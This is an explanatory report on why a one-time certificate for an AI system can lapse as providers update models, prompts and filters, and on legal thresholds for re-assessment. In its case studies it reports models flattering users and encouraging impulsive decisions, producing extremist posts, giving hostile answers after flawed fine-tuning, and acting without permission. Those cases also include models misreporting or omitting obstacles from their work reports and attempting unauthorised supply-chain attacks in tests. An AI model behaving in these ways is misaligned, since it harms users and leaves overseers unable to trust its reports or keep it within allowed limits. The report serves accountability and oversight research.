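# Re-certifying AI systems and comparing their behaviour across versions

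## What an AI certificate covers and what can change afterwards

An AI certificate is a statement by an independent assessor that a specified AI system met a stated standard when it was examined. Re-certification is a new assessment, made after a set time or a change to the system, that decides whether the certificate stays valid. Chatbots and other services built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, change often. After release, developers keep retraining the models, rewriting their instructions and adjusting the filters around them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the most capable ("frontier") systems, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that a finding that was accurate on the day of an audit may mislead in some respects within days or weeks.

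### Evaluation, audit, certification

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on a language model that it pays the developer to use. A tester sends the chatbot 10,000 questions about fees and finds ten wrong answers. This test is an evaluation, a term Brundage and colleagues use for any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Deciding whether ten wrong answers are too many requires a standard, but an evaluation doesn't need one.

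An audit needs requirements that are set before it begins. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two international standards bodies' vocabulary for testing and certifying products, defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about an object and judging objectively how far it fulfils specified requirements. For the bank, the requirements might be at most fifty wrong answers in 10,000, a member of staff who takes over every complaint, and logs that go back a year. The auditor would then have to read the logs and watch the staff as well as question the chatbot.

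Certification adds a decision and a formal statement that the chatbot fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC reserve the word for statements by a third party, someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the object as a user. If the bank issues the statement itself, the statement is a declaration, even if the bank hires a consultant to do the work under its control. The bank also cannot certify the model underneath its chatbot, however carefully it tests it, because it buys the model and so has a user's interest in it.

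Every such statement covers a certain range of objects or characteristics, called its scope, and can lapse. ISO and IEC use "surveillance" for systematically repeating assessment work to keep a statement valid, "suspension" for restricting it temporarily, and "withdrawal" for its revocation by the body that issued it. Re-certification is a related procedure. If the developer replaces the model under the bank's chatbot in June, the assessor examines the chatbot again and renews, restricts or withdraws the certificate.

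Some certificates cover an organisation rather than its products. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the former international association of accreditation bodies, notes that people most often associate certification with management standards such as ISO 9001. The AI counterpart, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared it with nine other governance instruments and rated it strong on assurance, but found that it requires no evidence of a system's effects on people. A bank could therefore hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its chatbot misquotes fees. Two other schemes in the comparison, IEEE CertifAIEd and the Swiss Digital Trust Label, come closer to certifying a product, and the Swiss label is the only one of the ten instruments that the paper rates as a strong signal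 to buyers.

### The model and the system around it

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training. The bank's customers use a deployed system, which combines the model with a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer does not see), filters, tools, routing rules and settings. A test of the model alone can miss a fault in any of these other parts, or find a fault that a filter would have caught.

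Most testing nevertheless covers only the model. Papakonstantinou and colleagues make this one of their main criticisms of current practice, though they have reason to stress it because they are arguing for a certification scheme. But Brundage and colleagues, who propose a different remedy, also report that assessments concentrate on technical systems, often only on models, and seldom look at safeguards or the organisation.

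Even "the model" is ambiguous, because it can mean a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one identifiable version that does not change, while an alias is a product name that can point to different snapshots over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI providers disclose after release, traced deepseek-chat, the alias through which the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers its model to other companies' software. The model behind that alias went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Google tells customers that its auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model, and Anthropic warns that its aliases change over time.

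A bank that builds its chatbot on an alias may find that the underlying model has changed, even though the bank itself changed nothing. It can usually avoid this by asking for a dated snapshot. Turning down the model's randomness does not help, although some users think it guarantees repeatable results. It reduces variation within one snapshot but does not affect which snapshot is used. A dated name does not prove much by itself either, since the provider supplies it and the customer has to take it on trust. Abraham and Bucknall found one stronger arrangement at the hosting company Replicate, which labels each version with a code computed from its contents. An evaluator who notes the code can check later that the same files are still running.

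### Three layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into three layers.

Changes at the model layer alter the weights. The developer may train the model further, replace it with a smaller one trained to imitate it (distillation), or store its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation). Quantisation is easy to overlook because the model's name and original weights stay the same. Together AI, a hosting company, states the precision at which it runs OpenAI's freely available model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which runs the same model, does not.

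The system layer is everything that surrounds the weights when the model is in use. It includes the system prompt, the classifiers that screen requests and answers, the retrieval component that fetches documents, the tools the model may use, the rules that route requests among several models, the computing power allowed for each answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model reads. Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not, so a safety score measured through one service may not hold for the other.

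The surface layer is the product as users access it. A developer's consumer chatbot and its API may behave differently even under the same model name, and a provider may switch models during a conversation.

The bank's chatbot could go wrong at any of them. The developer might train the model to be more obliging, and it might start to accept customers' mistaken claims about their fees. The bank might give the chatbot a tool for looking up accounts. The weights would be unchanged, but the chatbot could now reveal another customer's balance, which it couldn't do when the assessor examined it. Or the bank might launch a phone app that runs on a different snapshot from its website, when the certificate describes only the website.

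Abraham and Bucknall observe that present governance rules attach mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system around it. They had only public documents and ordinary access, so they could not see hidden prompts or routing, or determine how often each layer changes. Their study does show why a certificate's scope matters. A certificate that covers only a snapshot remains formally valid when the bank adds the account tool, while one that covers every component is voided by a spelling correction in the system prompt. The threshold for a material change, one large enough to call for disclosure, new tests or a new certificate, lies somewhere between these extremes, and laws and proposals set it in different places.

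A change can be material whether or not the provider discloses it. A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose for a named version and date. An unannounced change to a safety classifier is a silent update even if the model's weights do not change. A fully documented new set of weights is not a silent update, though it may well invalidate a certificate.

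### What exists today

The most familiar safety document is the system card, a developer's own report on the properties and risks of a new release. OpenAI's forty-page card for GPT-5 gives safety scores by category for several variants, under names such as gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI's programming interface, however, offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which snapshots were tested. Abraham and Bucknall found similar problems at all nine providers they surveyed. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested version. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest across several internal versions.

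Brundage and colleagues compare system cards to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and an auditor then checks. Most system cards have not had that independent check. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer that documents a weakness reveals it to competitors, regulators and anyone who might sue, which puts it at a disadvantage to developers that publish little.

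Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as in helping to make biological weapons, at which the developer promises stronger protection. Nine give conditions for halting a release. These frameworks are closer to a standard than system cards are, but each developer writes its own, and all twelve allow for later revision. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version METR had read. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, but they still choose the thresholds.

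Government institutes in Britain and the United States have also tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. METR has reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. But they report that, as of the end of 2025, participation was voluntary and confined to a few developers, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and developers often updated a system without letting the evaluators back in. They conclude that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist. Several of them work for organisations that would supply such audits, which is a reason to be more cautious about the remedy they propose than about their description of current practice.

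### Why none of this is a certificate

Aircraft and medical devices need a certificate before they can be sold. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes the same regime for frontier AI, calls this approval regulation, under which a firm may not market a product until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration approves types of aircraft this way, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs and medical devices.

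The drug rules grew out of a case in which the manufacturer had tested its product. In 1937 the laboratory of S. E. Massengill Co. cleared a liquid form of a common medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and it killed more than a hundred people. Massengill had chosen its own requirements, and no one outside the firm could refuse the product. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

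AI developers today test far more seriously than that, but the structure is still similar. The developer reports its own results in a system card, and no independent body decides whether they are good enough. The developer also sets the requirements in its safety framework. Outside evaluators are independent in principle, but they have no common standard, and their findings do not by themselves stop a release.

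The difficulty of certifying AI systems is part of the reason, along with reluctance. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would draw up a list of requirements while the developer is still training the model, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer would have to pass them all before release, and approval would carry conditions for use and continuing safety duties. *Certified Safe* counts the list and the experiments among the scheme's main difficulties, because nobody yet knows how to write a complete set of requirements for a general-purpose model or how to test each one reliably. Food inspectors can draw on a century of research, as Brundage and colleagues note, while the science of AI safety is young. Established regimes do not certify everything either. In the European Union, manufacturers may declare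 many products compliant themselves, but an accredited outside body must examine the high-risk ones.

### Three remedies

The remedies in this report each provide different information about a system that has changed. Re-certification shows whether the system still passes. A cross-version audit gives two or more versions the same tests to find out what has changed. In safety-resource disclosure, a developer reports the money, staff, computing power or time that it gives to safety work, which shows the effort behind the result.

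An AI system can keep its certificate even if it makes more errors than before. Suppose a bank's chatbot gave ten wrong answers in 10,000 in March and gives forty in October. The limit is fifty, so the assessor renews the certificate. Comparing the two versions shows that errors have quadrupled, which the bank would surely want to know, but it doesn't show whether forty is acceptable, because the comparison has no limit. Neither result shows whether the developer spent an afternoon or three months looking for faults before releasing the update. The time spent affects how many faults may remain outside the test, though a long search doesn't prove that the product is safe.

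All three are also open to strategic behaviour by the audited party, which knows the rules and can adapt to them. For instance, it can use its discretion over the timing, definitions and coverage of its reports. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) examines these kinds of discretion. One therefore has to judge a rule by how developers behave once they have adjusted to it.

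## Why certifying an AI system once may fail

The argument against relying on a single certificate has four premises: a certificate rests on evidence about one configuration of a system, providers later change the configuration they serve, some of those changes alter the property that was certified, and people outside the company often cannot tell when this has happened. If all four are true, a bank that bought a certified chatbot in March has little reason to rely on the certificate in October, even though nobody misled it. A certificate can also go out of date while the system stays the same, because attackers find new methods and customers find new uses.

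### What the assessor's evidence covers

A certificate rests on one configuration almost by definition, since an assessor can only test the system that exists on the day. Suppose the assessor of the bank's chatbot draws 10,000 questions at random from last year's customer enquiries and finds ten wrong answers. The true rate across all of last year's enquiries probably lies between about 5 and 18 wrong answers in 10,000, well under the limit of fifty. That range allows for chance in the sampling, but not for a new model, a rewritten system prompt, or customers who start asking about mortgages. To apply the result to a later version, the assessor has to assume that the later version behaves like the earlier one, and testing the earlier version on more questions in March does not support that assumption.

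Even for the configuration that the assessor examined, the evidence is weaker than it appears. The American standards institute NIST held three workshops in 2025 on monitoring AI systems after release, and its staff reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) report on this work in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They note that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that a model may give different answers to the same question. They conclude that AI systems need repeated tests after release as well as tests before it.

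### How the served system changes

Abraham and Bucknall built their Silent Updates Scorecard to measure how openly providers handle changes after release. It covers nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, services such as Groq and Amazon's Bedrock that run models for other companies' software. For each developer, one rater answered twenty-nine questions using public documents and ordinary API access. The questions include whether a customer can fix an exact version, whether the changelog mentions safety, and how many days' notice the developer gives before it retires a model. A yes earns one point and a numerical answer up to three, for a maximum of 37. The rater kept the passage behind each answer, more than 270 entries in all, and checked archived pages where the current documents had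 changed or did not settle the question.

The mean score was 16.4, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. Cohere's 22 is arguably the better result, because Cohere has no comparable consumer chatbot and could earn only 35 points. The seven hosts were scored on a separate list of four questions, and six of them scored three. The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals, which are hard to interpret because a point for offering a random-seed setting counts as much as a point for naming the version that went through the safety tests.

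Providers' own records leave little doubt that served systems change. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten releases so that customers' software would go on working, and upgraded the model behind it. Groq states that it automatically sends requests for some older Llama models to newer ones. Consumer products change at a similar pace. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within a year of its launch. That is about one every ten weeks, and each involved new training under the same name.

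All of these changes are documented. DeepSeek's ten releases are in its public release notes, so they don't show that DeepSeek concealed anything. The premise therefore holds, and the true rate of change could be far higher than the documented rate, because edits to hidden prompts and filters may leave no public record.

### When a change alters the certified property

Certifying an AI system once may fail because an update can change the property the assessor certified, and the provider may not foresee the change. This risk exists even though most updates probably leave most properties unchanged.

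In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the models had improved on some tasks and declined on others. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates*, by the research group TAIRC, recounts the study and the criticism that followed. Some of the June code had seemed to fail only because the model wrapped it in different formatting, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that readers were confusing a change in behaviour with a loss of ability. The distinction matters to an assessor, but either problem will break a product that feeds the model's code straight into another program.

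OpenAI's update of GPT-4o in April 2025 is better documented, because the company published an account of the failure. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers using several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

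OpenAI tested the combined model before release. The results of its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

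A certificate issued in March stating that GPT-4o does not encourage users to act on impulse would have been wrong by the end of April. If the certificate had instead stated only that the model refuses requests from malicious users, which is what the safety tests that could block a release at OpenAI mostly measured, the model might well have passed the same tests again and been re-certified while it was flattering people into bad decisions. The case is good evidence that updates can change a safety property, but repeating an assessment helps only if the standard covers the property that changed.

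Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began producing extremist replies in July 2025 without any new training, if the company's explanation is right. On 8 July it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, in some cases unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's statement at length. According to the statement, a change to code upstream of the chatbot late on 7 July restored a set of old instructions. xAI's staff traced the behaviour to a few lines by removing instructions and watching the effect. The lines told Grok to reply like a human, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and not to fear offending people, so it matched extremist posts too. The change was live for sixteen hours.

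xAI later told members of Congress, in a letter that Jewish Insider obtained, that the posts came from this code and not from the underlying language model. The company has an interest in keeping the model's reputation separate from the incident, and outsiders cannot check the claim. If it is true, a certificate that covered only the weights would have stayed accurate all day.

These two failures had particular causes, but an experiment suggests that more careful engineering may not be enough to prevent others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a small set of selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were hostile or harmful, such as saying that AI should enslave humans,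 while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class. So the model had apparently learned something broader than a coding habit from the way the examples presented the flaws.

An assessor therefore cannot reliably tell from the subject of an update what it will affect. A developer that retrains a model to write better code cannot assume that a certificate about medical advice still holds. But the experiment used deliberately bad training data, unlike ordinary updates, and the researchers chose questions that would reveal the effect. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often ordinary updates have such side effects.

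OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra points to a more ordinary cause. Customers want an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) to finish the job. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 had become better at this, but was also more likely to carry on without asking permission, to use outside tools when that was unsafe, and to misreport what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted limits and still have it push through obstacles. If so, a developer can weaken a certified property by making an improvement its customers want. The case shows that a safety property can get worse from one version to the next even when the developer is checking for it. It does not show a certificate failing in use, since OpenAI never released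 the model.

All of these cases became known because something went wrong or because a company held a product back. No comparable record exists of updates that changed nothing important, so nobody yet knows what share of updates would invalidate a given certificate.

### What outsiders can and cannot tell

The Scorecard's clearest result is that an outsider could not trace an API answer back to the evaluation of the model that produced it for any of the nine developers. Even when the API returns a dated model name, the name does not identify the system prompt or the filters. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the model that a developer tested and the model that customers use a chain of custody, the term that courts use for evidence. They also checked each developer's latest safety document for an exact identifier for the tested version, continued access to that version through the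 API, and enough detail about the method for someone else to repeat the tests.

Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, and six compare the safety of successive versions, so a lack of testing is not the explanation. Eight keep a public changelog, though the entries mostly record launches and prices. Only two mark changes relevant to safety, and three or four (the paper gives both numbers) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None of the seven developers with a consumer chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot runs on.

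One rater assigned all the scores. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified them, but nobody scored the developers independently, so a second rater might have reached somewhat different totals. Meta's API was partly closed to the public during the study, which may have lowered its score. The finding that no developer offers a full link is less doubtful, because Abraham and Bucknall searched the documents again for counterexamples to every zero across the sample. However, this finding concerns only public proof. All nine companies may be serving the model that was tested, but customers could not confirm it. Abraham and Bucknall also use the result to argue for new disclosure rules, which gives them some reason to set a demanding test.

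The published results can also change. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported the next day that the company had already changed several benchmark figures in its announcement. Correcting a figure is normal and often right, but anyone checking the served model against the published results now has to record which version of the results they used.

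In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), American lawmakers asked xAI what had become of a promise it made after Grok engaged in Holocaust denial following an update in May. xAI had blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that nobody would be able to change Grok's prompts without review. The lawmakers also asked whether tests before the updates of May and 4 July had shown any sign of antisemitism. Although they had more influence than most outsiders, they had to ask the company because no public record would have answered their questions. xAI traced the July failure to a code change on 7 July, three days after the July update the lawmakers had asked about.

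Outsiders can detect a change, though, when it is large and visible. The public noticed Grok's behaviour within hours, and OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, partly because of what users told it. A smaller change is harder to detect, such as the bank's chatbot going from ten wrong answers in 10,000 to forty. An employee who reads fifty conversations a day, with one question in each, would come across an error about every twenty working days before the update and every five afterwards. The employee could easily take a month or two to suspect that anything had changed, and longer to rule out chance.

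Disclosure alone would not be enough. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) study what happens when people who have learned to work with an AI system receive a new version of it. A doctor may know from experience that a diagnostic system raises too many alarms for one group of patients, and discount those alarms. If an update fixes the fault, the doctor goes on discounting alarms that are now correct. The developer may have documented the change in full, but a clinician will not read release notes during an emergency. Ferrario and Hatherley add that many changes of this kind fall below the threshold at which European law requires a new assessment, and that notifying users of every change would overload them. On this account, a certificate can remain valid, and deservedly so, while users have lost part of their reason for relying on the system as they do.

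### How a certificate can lapse without an update

The certificate may still be out of date even if the bank avoids all this by freezing its chatbot, so that the weights, prompt, filters and tools in October are the ones the assessor examined in March.

One reason is that attacks improve. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, and people keep inventing new ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes how the company tests the new model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then attacks it again with its latest automated methods. An assessor who tests a chatbot in March can use only the attacks that exist then. If somebody publishes a better one in June, the chatbot becomes less safe, even if its developer hasn't changed it.

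The systems connected to the chatbot also change. The chatbot may look up accounts in a database that another department of the bank runs. If that department adds customers' home addresses to the records, the chatbot could reveal them, even though its lookup tool is the same.

The way people use a system can also change after it is certified. OpenAI says in its account of the GPT-4o failure that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice to a degree it had not seen even a year earlier. An assessor who had sampled questions from the previous year would have tested few such conversations, where flattery does much more damage than in a request for a recipe. The standard itself can also become outdated. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year.

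Comparing versions cannot reveal any of this, because there is only one version to test. Somebody has to examine the old system again, with new attacks and a new sample of questions.

### Pinning a snapshot

A company that builds on an API can avoid unannounced model changes, the most obvious cause of drift, by staying on a dated snapshot. Five of the nine developers in the Scorecard document a way to do this. People who use a consumer chatbot usually don't have this option. Even with a fixed snapshot, other parts of the system can still change, such as Azure's separate content filter for OpenAI's models.

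The customer also cannot keep using the same version forever. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026. Amazon's Bedrock service listed the model until September, 143 days later, and kept one of Cohere's models for about eleven months after Cohere had retired it. Moving to another host therefore lets the customer use a model for longer, but with different filters and settings around it. A customer who keeps an old version also keeps every weakness that the developer has fixed in later ones.

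Pinning sets a date for a change that could otherwise come on any day, so the bank can have the replacement assessed before switching to it. Re-certification is still necessary, but pinning makes it much easier to organise.

### Whether newer versions are safer

Developers often improve safety from one generation to the next, in which case an old certificate arguably understates the new version's safety. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

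Britain's AI Security Institute got a different result on one narrow question, which was whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack that nobody had authorised. Such an attack reaches its victims through software they already trust. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, though the institute gave GPT-5.5 fewer tests. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. Part of the increase may also reflect greater skill, because a weaker model may attempt such an attack and fail. OpenAI and the institute can both be right, because a model can behave better across a broad set of tests and worse on one of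 them.

The next release was similarly mixed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after holding back GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement in the system card that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined, and adjusted the model's refusals in response.

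A certificate covers a particular property, which can get worse even when the system improves on average, and the average improvement doesn't help people who depend on that property. Small risks also add up over many updates. Suppose that each update has a 5 per cent chance of pushing the bank's chatbot over its limit, independently of the others. DeepSeek documented ten updates for its alias, and over that many the chance that at least one pushes the chatbot over its limit is about 40 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and the real figure could be much lower. But even if most updates make a system safer, there can still be quite a high chance that its certificate has failed at some point since the assessor signed it.

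### Testing at major releases

Developers can also reply that they already do this work. Of the nine developers in the Scorecard, all but Mistral, DeepSeek and AI21 document that they repeat substantial safety tests at major releases. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI commits to a full assessment of severe risks at least once a year and says it may run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points in between.

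Changes other than major releases also matter. The code that made Grok's behaviour worse in 2025 was not a release and was live for only sixteen hours, so an annual assessment would almost certainly have missed it. OpenAI regarded its GPT-4o update as fairly subtle and did not actively announce it. It concluded from the episode that no launch is small, and has since promised to announce even subtle updates and to treat problems of personality and behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

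GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence on the developers' side. OpenAI found that the new model was worse than the old one and gave up a planned October launch while competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. No outside assessor forced it to. Yet outsiders learned little about how it made the decision. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes, the original report did not identify them. OpenAI set the safety threshold, ran the tests and judged the result. Another developer could have seen the same decline, set a slightly lower threshold and released the model, and its customers would have had no way to know.

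## Which changes should require a new certificate

Deciding which changes are material requires deciding when an updated system is still the one the assessor certified. Ferrario and Hatherley interpret the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, to mean that a system remains legally the same as long as its changes stay within what the original assessment covered.

For certification, two versions count as the same if the evidence about the old one still supports the certificate for the new one. Nobody can observe that directly, so lawmakers and researchers look instead at the amount of retraining or at changes in purpose, measured behaviour or listed components.

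### Amount of retraining

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, explains that a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model may legally become the model's provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for such a change, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

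It helps that a company can work this out from its own records before it starts, but computing power is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues made GPT-4o give hostile answers to some unrelated questions by training it on only 6,000 flawed programming examples. If each example contained 500 tokens (short pieces of text) and the original model had learned from ten trillion, the extra training would have used about one three-millionth of the original computing power, roughly a million times less than the Commission's threshold.

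The threshold is also used to decide who is responsible for a modified model. It doesn't show whether the model still meets a standard, as a certificate would. Later training by the original developer doesn't count towards the threshold, because the guidelines treat that training as part of the same model's life.

### Purpose and compliance in European law

Under the AI Act, a material change to a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, is called a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text, defines this as a change made after the system has reached the market or entered service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or modify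 the intended purpose that the assessment covered. A system changed in this way must undergo a new conformity assessment under the European Commission's *Article 43*, even if its current user continues to use it.

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A bank's chatbot that answers questions about fees is probably not high-risk. If the bank uses it to decide who is creditworthy, it becomes a high-risk system and needs an assessment, even if its code hasn't changed. No technical test would reveal this change of purpose, but a test of purpose alone would miss a change that made the chatbot worse at answering those questions.

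The wording on compliance is less clear. Article 3 covers changes that affect compliance, while Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers changes that "may affect" it and gives a new operating system as an example. The recital's wording would cover many more updates. When CERRE published its study in June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. CERRE suggests starting from the EU's general guide to product rules. The guide's rule of thumb is that a modification is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, either creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and calls for new protective measures. The manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect.

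CERRE applies the definition of a substantial modification to the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. This is likely to be a substantial modification, because the system's purpose, data and functions all change. Other changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it regularly on the latest twelve months of applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in a settings menu. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer version. Any of these could change who gets an interview, and CERRE wants the Commission to clarify in its guidelines which of them are substantial modifications.

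The definition also works badly when systems depend on one another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system gives each patient a risk score before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses the score to set how readily it raises an alarm. The scoring system's provider recalibrates it on newer data, as announced in the original assessment, and the scores for elderly patients become more accurate. Judged alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the ward system may miss a patient who is getting worse, even though its own provider has changed nothing.

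CERRE points out that general-purpose chatbots generally have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare an update with. The Act's main rule on material change therefore does not fit the systems that the public most often sees change.

No provider has yet had to follow these rules. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since July 2026, did not change the definition or the duty to reassess, but it postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. A type of system lawfully on the market before the requirements apply may stay there without an assessment until its provider makes a "significant change" to its design, which is another threshold with different wording.

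Under Article 43, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most of the listed uses. The vendor of a hiring system, for example, would decide whether its own update was substantial and, if so, reassess the system. ISO/IEC would call the result a declaration, because no independent body takes part.

### Changes approved in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning its changes. Under Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn after it reaches the market, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the initial assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. Most chatbots do not learn in this way, because their developers train a new version and replace the old one. But the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw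 or planned, so a provider that describes a wide range of future updates in its first assessment may avoid many later assessments. CERRE calls this a strategic choice for providers.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. With a plan, the manufacturer can get certain changes approved in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley describe the two parts of the agency's original scheme: a specification of the changes the manufacturer expects to make, and a protocol of methods and controls for making them safely. The agency's final guidance of December 2024 also calls for an assessment of benefits and risks. A plan is voluntary, and the agency reviews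 it together with the device.

For example, a company that sells software for finding tumours in scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state how many tumours the retrained version must find and on which test images. If a new version passes, the company can release it without another submission. If it fails, or if the company wants the software to find fractures too, the plan does not cover the release.

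The American plan is stronger because an outside authority decides in advance which changes are acceptable. Under the European exemption, the provider of a hiring system would both write and approve the plan. For general-purpose models, the side effects that Betley and colleagues found are a problem for both arrangements, because a plan would have to include tests far outside the subject of the training. A statistical comparison of the old and new versions can show whether a change stayed within its declared area, but only on the questions included in the comparison.

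### California's substantially modified models

California's Senate Bill 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

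The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Each developer can fit the rule to its own way of working, and outsiders can at least criticise the published criterion. But the rule would probably not have led to a report on the GPT-4o update of April 2025, even if the law had been in force, because OpenAI regarded that update as fairly subtle. Even where the rule applies, it requires only a report by the developer, not a new decision by an assessor.

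### Change in measured behaviour

An assessor could ignore what the developer did and look only at how the system behaves now. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate with two fixed terms. A public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of inputs for which the certificate holds. The certificate then states that

P(failure) ≤ δ for inputs within ε.

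An assessor can later repeat the test with the same δ and ε, and the result either confirms the certificate or defeats it.

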